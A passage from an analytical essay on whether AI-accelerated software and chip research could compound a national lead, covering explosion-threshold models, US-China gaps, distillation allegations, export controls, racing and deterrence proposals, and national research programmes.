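
But human researchers must have duplicated each other's work too, and historical data show only the ratio of λ to β. If λ was always 0.5, the true βH is 0.1 and the threshold for chip research goes back to 20 per cent. The penalty therefore raises the threshold only if AI systems duplicate work more than people did, which they might. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level, but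 copies of a single model may have much less varied ideas than a million people would.

#### What the simulation adds

The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but not when. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in every other sector. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point where its quantities become infinite.

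Putting these shares into the condition gives 1 for software, 0.25 for chip research, 0.05 for final output and 0.03 for general research, or 1.33 in total. Software alone would equal the threshold of 1, and chip research accounts for about three-quarters of the excess. The result is also fragile, since raising βS from 1 to 1.5 would lower the total to 0.99, and growth would not be explosive.

### Grids, weapons and the estimate for chips

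The model has no separate sector for electricity grids or weapons, so better grid planning can enter only as part of general research or final output, where it has little effect. A model with its own grid sector would probably need different values for different countries. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of computing, a developer can buy about 1 per cent more computing when the price of electricity falls by 10 per cent. Where a developer has chips but cannot get a grid connection, 10 per cent more power could mean 10 per cent more computing.

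Weapons would count as output in such a model, but a country cannot reinvest a missile in chips.

The value of 0.2 for chips is a larger problem because it comes from four decades in which chipmakers could shrink transistors reliably. TSMC's move from 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre production took three years and cut power use by 25 to 30 per cent at the same speed. That is 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work per watt, while a doubling every two years would have given 2.8 times. If research effort grew by 7 per cent a year and chips improved only at this slower rate, β would be about 0.6 and AI would have to do roughly 60 per cent of chip research. This estimate is too pessimistic overall, because designers also gain from better circuits and packaging, but it shows how much depends on whether the old trend continues.

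Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and co-authors also counted all research spending, including laboratories and equipment. AI mainly replaces the thinking, which Forethought assumes makes up 60 per cent of chip research. AI would then have to do a third of the thinking to account for 20 per cent of all chip research, and the rest would still depend on test wafers and machines.

#### Factory delays

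Delays matter as much as the size of each gain. Ord calls the time a loop takes to complete one round its generation time. He puts it at seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better training methods and decades for a successor to EUV lithography.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model shows why generation time matters. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on them does all the research. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

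If one of the first two years is factory time, which AI cannot shorten, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, approaching one year each. Four doublings then take almost six years instead of less than four. Ord proves that a loop cannot produce infinite growth in a finite time unless its generation time falls towards zero. Chips spend months in a factory and new factories take years to build, so the singularity in the simulation is not a realistic forecast for hardware. Doubling chip performance every year would still be a very large change.

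### Weak links

The explosion condition assumes that plenty of AI work on some tasks can make up for slow work on others. Under Amdahl's law, which assumes it can't, AI that did 20 per cent of chip research could never make that research more than 1.25 times as fast overall.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this kind of objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that growth may depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however productive everything else becomes. Charles Jones developed the point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which calls such tasks weak links. Likely weak links in chip research include waiting for test wafers and working out why a new material fails.

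Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the speed required. If AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, only the tasks left to humans take time, so the pace of research doubles each time the human share halves, whether from 50 to 25 per cent or from 2 per cent to 1.

With β at 0.2, chip research alone reaches the threshold if each doubling of AI's capacity for work cuts the human share of the research by about 13 per cent of its current size. Each doubling then raises research effort by 15 per cent, just enough to offset the added difficulty of doubling chip performance again. For software research, with β at 1, the human share would have to halve with each doubling of AI's capacity.

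This reply is good in principle, but nobody knows whether automation will follow such a path, and the last tasks could easily be the hardest. If 5 per cent of chip research always had to wait for people or furnaces, research could never run more than 20 times as fast. That limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a huge temporary one. If β stayed at 0.2, a 20-fold increase in effort would produce about 22 extra doublings before progress fell back to its old pace, and chips would probably reach physical limits first. Chan and colleagues consider the argument about fast automation plausible but note that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard.

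Treating AI as a quantity of labour is also a problem because running more copies of a model doesn't supply an ability that the model lacks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. If only the amount mattered, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper rejects this as implausible.

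The standard estimates may also be too low for the same reason. Ord describes models based only on efficiency as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. A gain in ability is worth more than an equal gain in the number of systems if one brilliant system can do what a million mediocre ones cannot.

### Three loops with different speeds

A note from Forethought, where Davidson also works, separates the feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and code. In the chip-technology loop, it improves chip designs and the processes and machines used to make chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

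The table gives Forethought's rough probabilities that progress would accelerate after AI had fully automated the work in each loop. The times in the last column are estimates based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Loop | Probability alone | Probability with the faster loops | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | One to several years |
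| Chip production | 80% | 90% | Several years |

The loops that look most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest. Forethought called its note rough. The probabilities leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and they apply only after full automation, which for chip production means robots that can build and run a chip factory.

#### Software

Forethought estimates r, the number of times a technology doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and r equals 1/β if duplicated research is not a problem. The cited estimate for software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds that r is above 1 are close to even.

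Chan and colleagues use later estimates with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, though the 90 per cent intervals for two of the fields extend well below 1. They calculate that after full automation, if the average values held and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

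The same arithmetic gives infinite progress less than two months later, so the assumptions must fail at some point, possibly early. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Some gains that look like better software may have depended on larger computers, in which case the true r is lower.

Software developers also need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies the limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each model as the main obstacles. More efficient software could ease both by reducing the computation that experiments and training require. But Chan and colleagues report that if larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the available data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. The pace of software progress would then depend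 on chip progress, and a chip shortage would slow both loops.

Faster progress in AI software may do little for chips, grids or weapons. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at messier work. The progress could also be brief. For example, if software already runs at half of a chip's maximum efficiency, better code can at most double the software's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where a computer can check the answer, which would help a circuit designer more than an engineer looking for a contaminated chamber in a factory.

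#### Chip technology and chip production

For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of about 5, which matches a β of 0.2. It lowers this to 3 because thinking makes up only part of chip research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models. Finally, it lowers the figure to about 4 because easy ideas will run out, then slightly more because experts see physical limits approaching.

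The doubling is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that extra computing power keeps producing much better researchers. Without the doubling, the same final adjustment would leave r at about 2. That is still above 1, so there is a case for eventual acceleration in chip technology even without the most generous assumption. The case still relies on the Moore's law data, and the loop may be so slow that AI, factories and prices all change before it completes many rounds.

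Chip production needs fewer new ideas. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, output doubles when inputs double (r = 1), and any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1. Scarce materials could pull it below 1, though Forethought argues that innovation has usually more than made up for shortages. Getting started is difficult because today's factories depend on skilled technicians and specialised suppliers.

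Forethought adds the values of r for loops that run together. A software loop with an r of 0.8 would fade by itself, but with chip technology at 0.5 the total would be 1.3. However, if extra intelligence does little to speed up research, all the loops will be weaker than these estimates suggest.

### Is AI already speeding up AI?

The best public evidence concerns software. As described earlier, METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of improvement, probably mostly because of AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year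 away.

A single doubling doesn't justify that extrapolation, because a loop with half the critical strength would also eventually double the pace and then stop accelerating. METR notes that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the software loop directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. They calculated that progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model from February 2025. Even if AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that period, as the engineers reported in a survey,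 each point raised productivity by only about 9 per cent.

This puts the loop at about 60 per cent of the critical strength. The true figure for that period may be lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the current figure may be higher, because the average starts when AI coding agents were new, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Both judgements date from September 2026, before the newest models.

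Measures of activity show much larger changes. Anthropic engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure activity rather than progress, and an eightfold rise in code alongside a twofold rise in the pace of improvement is what one would expect if other tasks were holding research back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sensibly tracks the use of agents separately from results such as experiments and capability scores.

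Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

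Only weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, and AI can contribute a lot to each model without speeding up progress. More frequent releases don't prove that progress has sped up either, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. The October report deserves more weight for now because it included measurements.

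There is much less evidence for the chip loop. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI's share of chip research, though the explosion condition depends on that share more than on any other automation share. The gains at OpenAI, AMD and SK hynix are in particular circuits or manufacturing steps, so adding them up would not show how much of all chip research AI performs.

A direct test would be whether computing power per dollar or per watt doubles in less and less time, after adjusting for higher research spending. Engineers who start designing a chip with AI models from late 2026 will probably not have it running in large numbers before 2028, so even a strong effect would take years to appear in the data.

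## Whether the gap between countries grows

Even if progress in AI and progress in chips speed each other up in one country, other countries can copy many of the results. The leader pulls further ahead only if it advances faster than its rivals learn from it.

### A simple model of catching up

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Let L be the lead in years of progress at the follower's own pace. Let k be the extra speed the leader gains for each year of lead, and c the share of the gap that the follower closes each year by learning from the leader. Then

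dL/dt = (k − c)L.

One country's lead over another grows only if the rate at which the lead adds to itself (k) exceeds the rate at which the follower closes the gap by learning (c). If k is 0.1 per year and the follower learns nothing, the lead doubles in about seven years. If k stays the same but c is 0.25 per year, the lead halves in less than five years.

A fixed speed-up works differently. Suppose the leader's research is always 1.5 times as fast as the follower's, however large the lead. The equation becomes

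dL/dt = 0.5 − 0.25L,

and the lead settles at two years. A four-year lead would shrink to two, and a country that started level would slowly build up a two-year lead. A larger lead gives the follower more to copy, which is why a permanently faster country doesn't keep pulling away.

If the leader has both the fixed speed-up and a k of 0.1, the lead settles at 0.5/(0.25 − 0.1), or 3.3 years. If c then falls to 0.12, the lead grows to 25 years, but it still settles there rather than compounding.

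In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps used a similar rule for catching up. The model's main weakness is that c stays constant. A company that has never run a 7-nanometre process can't do much with the recipe for a 2-nanometre one, so c may fall as the gap widens. The follower also can never overtake the leader in the model, though Chinese companies have done so in batteries.

### How far behind China is

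American companies have made the most capable AI models for the past few years. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that since 2023 Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match American scores on its capabilities index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The figure covers only released models. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their new systems internally first, so the real gap could be larger.

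The gap in chips is much wider. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire expected, based on the companies' plans, that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. McGuire supports export controls, and the comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but the gap would still be very large with them included.

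In manufacturing, TSMC began volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC's 7-nanometre chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process still packed transistors less densely than the 5-nanometre processes its rivals introduced in 2020. SMIC's lag has therefore stayed at about five years or grown slightly.

These delays give a rough idea of how fast China learns. Suppose that American research is 1.5 times as fast as Chinese research would be without copying, and that both delays are stable. A seven-month delay in models is a lead of almost 0.9 years at China's own pace, so c exceeds k by nearly 0.6. The five-year delay in manufacturing is a lead of 7.5 years, so c exceeds k by only about 0.07.

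The figure of 1.5 is invented, but as long as it is the same in both fields, the margin is almost nine times as large in models as in manufacturing. A small rise in k could therefore make a manufacturing lead compound, whereas a lead in models would need a very large rise. However, AI has so far sped up chip factories much less than it has sped up software.

### Papers, people and suppliers

Competitors can learn a lot just from knowing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, without publishing its method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its weights and a description of how it was trained.

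Downloadable models spread such gains among countries. Chinese companies release many of the best ones, so American start-ups and smaller countries can build on Chinese work too. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models narrowed substantially on several benchmarks in 2024, but that developers still depend on advanced chips and large data centres. Bego thinks that if investors lose patience with expensive frontier models, attention could shift to cheaper open ones, which would help China and smaller countries compete.

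Theft can close a gap suddenly. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copied them could remove a lead of several months in days, if the spy's country had the chips to run the model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. Stolen factory recipes are less useful because they depend on particular machines and on people who know how to run them.

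Those people can move, however. SMIC's progress owed much to a former TSMC research director, and former ASML engineers helped build China's prototype EUV machine. In AI, migration has mostly favoured the United States. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank. But China can increasingly manage without returning emigrants. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

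Suppliers also carry knowledge and parts between rivals. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, mostly of older types of lithography machine. When TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip, it found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They send the stronger model a large number of questions and record its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. They then adjust their own model's parameters to minimise

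−Σ log p(y | x),

where y is the stronger model's answer to question x, and p is the probability that their own model gives to that answer. They save most of the cost of discovering good answers by trial and error.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports large gains from distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. The company trained a small open model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with R1. This model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error without R1's answers. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more trial and error. Distillation can therefore help a follower get close to the leader but probably not overtake it.

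In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, often through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

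Billions of tokens would be a tiny part of the text used to train a large model from scratch. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. But 800,000 long answers come to billions of tokens, so the alleged amount is easily enough for the later stage of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The public evidence for this is thin. The agencies say distillation makes development significantly shorter and cheaper but don't say by how many months or dollars. Some details are also puzzling. The models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1, though the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The models that Moonshot allegedly used include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

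Opinions differ on how much distillation matters. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling it part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The evidence better supports the view that it is one of several factors, since Chinese laboratories have also published original methods that others now use.

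China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Distillation is common, but the American complaint is mainly about false identities and broken terms of use, which defending the technique doesn't rebut.

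Access to American models can also speed up Chinese research directly. The three agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write and improve its own software. If a follower can rent the leader's best research tools, both countries speed up and k is smaller.

### Secrecy

A leader can reduce c by revealing less. American laboratories now publish few details of how they train their best models, and often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could also give innocent customers wrong ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that Chinese models built by distillation might not keep their abilities as detection improved, Axios reports.

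Keeping the best models in-house would be more effective, but it would cost a company sales. It could also raise k and lower c at once. If a laboratory had a model that greatly sped up AI research and used it only for its own work, its rivals could neither rent the model nor train on its answers. Past rates of catching up would then be a poor guide to future ones, because they come from years in which companies sold their best models to almost anyone.

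Chip factories need less deliberate secrecy, because so much of their engineers' skill is unwritten.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers. According to a report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), the Commerce Department later found that these were "nearly comparable" to the restricted chips for training models. It restricted them too in October 2023.

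*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that officials also underestimated how far Chinese companies could get with large numbers of weaker chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 chips, did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used almost four times as much power. That is a reasonable trade for a country with plenty of electricity, if it can make or buy enough chips.

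Chinese companies have also rented chips in other people's data centres. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the speech-recognition company iFlytek used Nvidia's restricted A100 chips this way. By 2026 renting had become "a path of least resistance" around the controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

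In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved to close this route. BIS (2026) says its new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which each have nearly the same processing performance as an H100, so renting a cluster of that size would require a licence.

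The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where buyers might pass them on to China. Some American-owned companies there are exempt. In May BIS had already reminded exporters, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for such chips wherever the companies are located. That requirement dates from 2023, so the reminder suggests that some exporters had overlooked it.

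American policy has sometimes loosened. In May 2025 the government stopped sales of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again about six weeks later as part of a trade deal. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some AI chips. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that these sales would help China develop better frontier models. But the licensed chips were still not reaching China in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). China was also an obstacle, since its customs officers had reportedly told agents in January that the H200 could not enter the country.

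### Do the controls preserve the lead?

Supporters of export controls can point to the gap in chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use slower and more expensive methods, and China has far fewer advanced AI chips than it wants. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A shortage of computing power limits how many experiments and AI agents a laboratory can run, so it could matter more as AI takes over research. The controls may then slow China's own progress as well as limit what it can copy.

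Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers they could not have won otherwise. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and SMIC preferred foreign machines. Once those supplies became unreliable, buying Chinese products offered insurance against losing them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Reuters reported two months later that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Each sale gives a local company money and experience, while Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on research. The argument serves Nvidia's interests, but it may still be sound.

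China wanted to make its own chips well before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, so the controls can't have caused the whole effort. They probably made private companies take it more seriously.

The model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the United States has a fixed speed-up of 1.5 and China's c is 0.25, which gives a lead of two years. If controls cut c to 0.1, the lead starts to grow towards five years. But if the controls also prompt China to invest more, so that its own pace rises from 1 to 1.3, the American advantage in pace falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the lead settles at two years again. Timing matters because China loses access to chips at once but may need a decade to build good substitutes.

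Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 export controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side. So far the bet has succeeded in chips, where China remains far behind, but much less clearly in AI models. The controls look most useful if the next few years of AI progress are unusually important. If the competition lasts for decades, the incentive they give China to replace American technology becomes a larger drawback.

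### A lead that several countries share

The table compares the main parts of the chain. Some figures are estimates from 2025 and may have changed.

| Part of the chain | Who is ahead | Approximate size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | United States | Seven months over China |
| AI chip design | United States | Chips five times as powerful as Huawei's |
| Making advanced chips | Taiwan | At least five years over China |
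| EUV lithography | Netherlands | About ten years over China |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | About four years over China |
| Advanced photoresists | Japan | No good estimate |
| New generating capacity | China | Ten times what the United States added in 2025 |
| Small drones and their parts | China | No good estimate |

The lithography figure compares 2019, when chipmakers first used EUV in mass production, with 2030, which people close to the Chinese project told Reuters was a realistic date for working chips. SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3 memory in 2022, and the Chinese company CXMT planned to start in 2026.

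The United States leads in only two of the eight rows. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, an early 2025 analysis that OpenAI helped fund, reports that American firms controlled more than half of the world's AI accelerators. It recommends that the country put "meaningful distance" between itself and its competitors in models, data centres, chips and energy. But owning chips is different from being able to make them, and it also recommends more American factories to reduce dependence on Taiwan.

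An American lead in AI chips is partly a lead of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If AI helps TSMC improve its factories, American chip designers benefit, but so do its customers elsewhere. These suppliers also decide how much China can learn. Washington has some power over them because their products contain American technology, and it has rewarded cooperation. The December 2024 export controls exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. But ASML and the Asian chip companies lose sales in China when they comply, so their governments may not always agree with Washington about how strict to be.

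Allies also compete with each other. In 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged several people over the theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre chip secrets, allegedly to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. Bego expects more governments to seek their own AI and infrastructure, partly because they no longer trust foreign suppliers. That could leave the world with several competing blocs.

China can also withhold supplies. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are needed for motors and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, then suspended the controls for a year. That year it also briefly stopped exports of simple chips from Nexperia, a Dutch-based company, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips as a result. Marciniak calls this influence structural power, because it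 comes from control of bottlenecks and not directly from military strength.

### Racing, sabotage and pre-emption

Governments may act on the belief that a lead compounds before anyone knows whether it does. If k − c is 0.1, a two-year lead grows to 5.4 years in a decade, and a rival that expects this has a reason to act early. If k − c is −0.15, the same lead shrinks to less than half a year, and the rival can wait. A government that wrongly believes k − c is positive might start a war over a lead that would have shrunk anyway.

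An old danger in international politics is that a declining power may fight now because a rising one can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals could take or threaten pre-emptive action if they expect another country to gain a decisive military lead. They also note that technology may spread to rivals and that AI may help defenders more than attackers in some fields, both of which weaken the case for pre-emption.

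Racing can make AI itself less safe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can each move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. In some cases it also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything. If followers can catch up, a team loses less by coming second, so it gives up less by being careful.

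*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how such a race could turn into sabotage. In its diagram, fear of a rival leads a country to invest in chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. The rival can respond by building up its own supplies or by damaging the other country's, for example through economic pressure, cyberattacks or air strikes. The paper mentions Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example of air strikes. The diagram contains no measured quantities, so it can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is. It also equates national power in AI with computing capacity, which makes data centres look like especially attractive targets.

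The best-known proposal to control this danger relies on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would sabotage any rival's AI project that came too close to giving it complete dominance, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and urges governments to stabilise it by agreeing on how to escalate and by building data centres far from cities. Pruet and colleagues note that the argument rests on the fear that a rival will dominate and the fear that it will lose control of its AI.

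Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a better training method may look like ordinary data-centre work. Nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that threats of attack could make a crisis more likely, because each side would fear an early strike. Sabotage might only cause a delay, and developers could spread their work over more sites or hide it. The threat is also least reliable in the case that matters most, a software advance that takes only a few months.

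Other researchers prefer to limit the race by treaty. In 2025 staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used to train models and require inspections of large groups of chips. This would address the fear more directly, since neither country would need to attack to stop the other. But inspectors would have to find hidden chips, and the cap would have to fall as better software made each chip more useful. The agreement would also require trust that the two governments don't have now.

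Some measures meant to protect a lead can make rivals more afraid of it. Secrecy hides how large the lead is, and export controls slow rivals' efforts to catch up, so a lead that would have faded is more likely to grow.

### The talks of late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The May meeting in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI, Stan reports. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They did agree to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could help in a crisis, for instance if one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's computers and the victim took it for an attack.

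In November they met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports agreement on minimum guardrails but gives no details. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

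The new American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit. Two days earlier, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two governments are discussing how to use AI safely while each tries to keep the other from gaining an advantage in it. Nothing they have announced limits the pace of AI research or lets either country check how far ahead the other is.

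## National programmes, production and adoption

Faster research adds to a country's power only when someone makes the resulting technology in quantity and people use it. The country that invents a technology may not be the best at producing and using it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but in 2022 the IEA put China's share of every main stage of solar panel manufacturing at more than 80 per cent.

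Production can be slow even when the design already exists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army wanted many more 155-millimetre artillery shells. The basic design was decades old and Congress provided billions of dollars, yet monthly output took about three years to rise from roughly 14,000 shells to 40,000. The army's suppliers needed new factories, machine tools and explosives, which a shell designed by AI would also have required.

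How widely a country adopts AI tools matters as much as how good the tools are. If one country's tool raises a company's output by 20 per cent, and companies that make up a tenth of its economy use it, national output rises by 2 per cent. A rival's older tool might add only 15 per cent, but if companies that make up 40 per cent of its economy use it, the rival's national output rises by 6 per cent.

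### What a state can add to private research

Governments can't easily outspend technology companies on computing. The US Department of Energy says its supercomputers can perform more than 4 × 10²¹ low-precision calculations a second (4 zettaflops) and draw about 230 MW. Developers planned about 1,200 MW for a single OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas. Public supercomputers are still valuable for secret work and for university scientists who couldn't afford to rent so many chips.

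States have a clearer advantage in data. IFP points out that Brookhaven National Laboratory started the archive of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold. No company would have paid for decades of measurements on the chance that someone would one day train a model on them.

States also own test sites that are too expensive or dangerous for most companies to run. The Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory can expose nuclear fuel to years' worth of radiation in weeks or months. The laboratory also has a test range where engineers can attack or overload grid equipment without blacking out a city.

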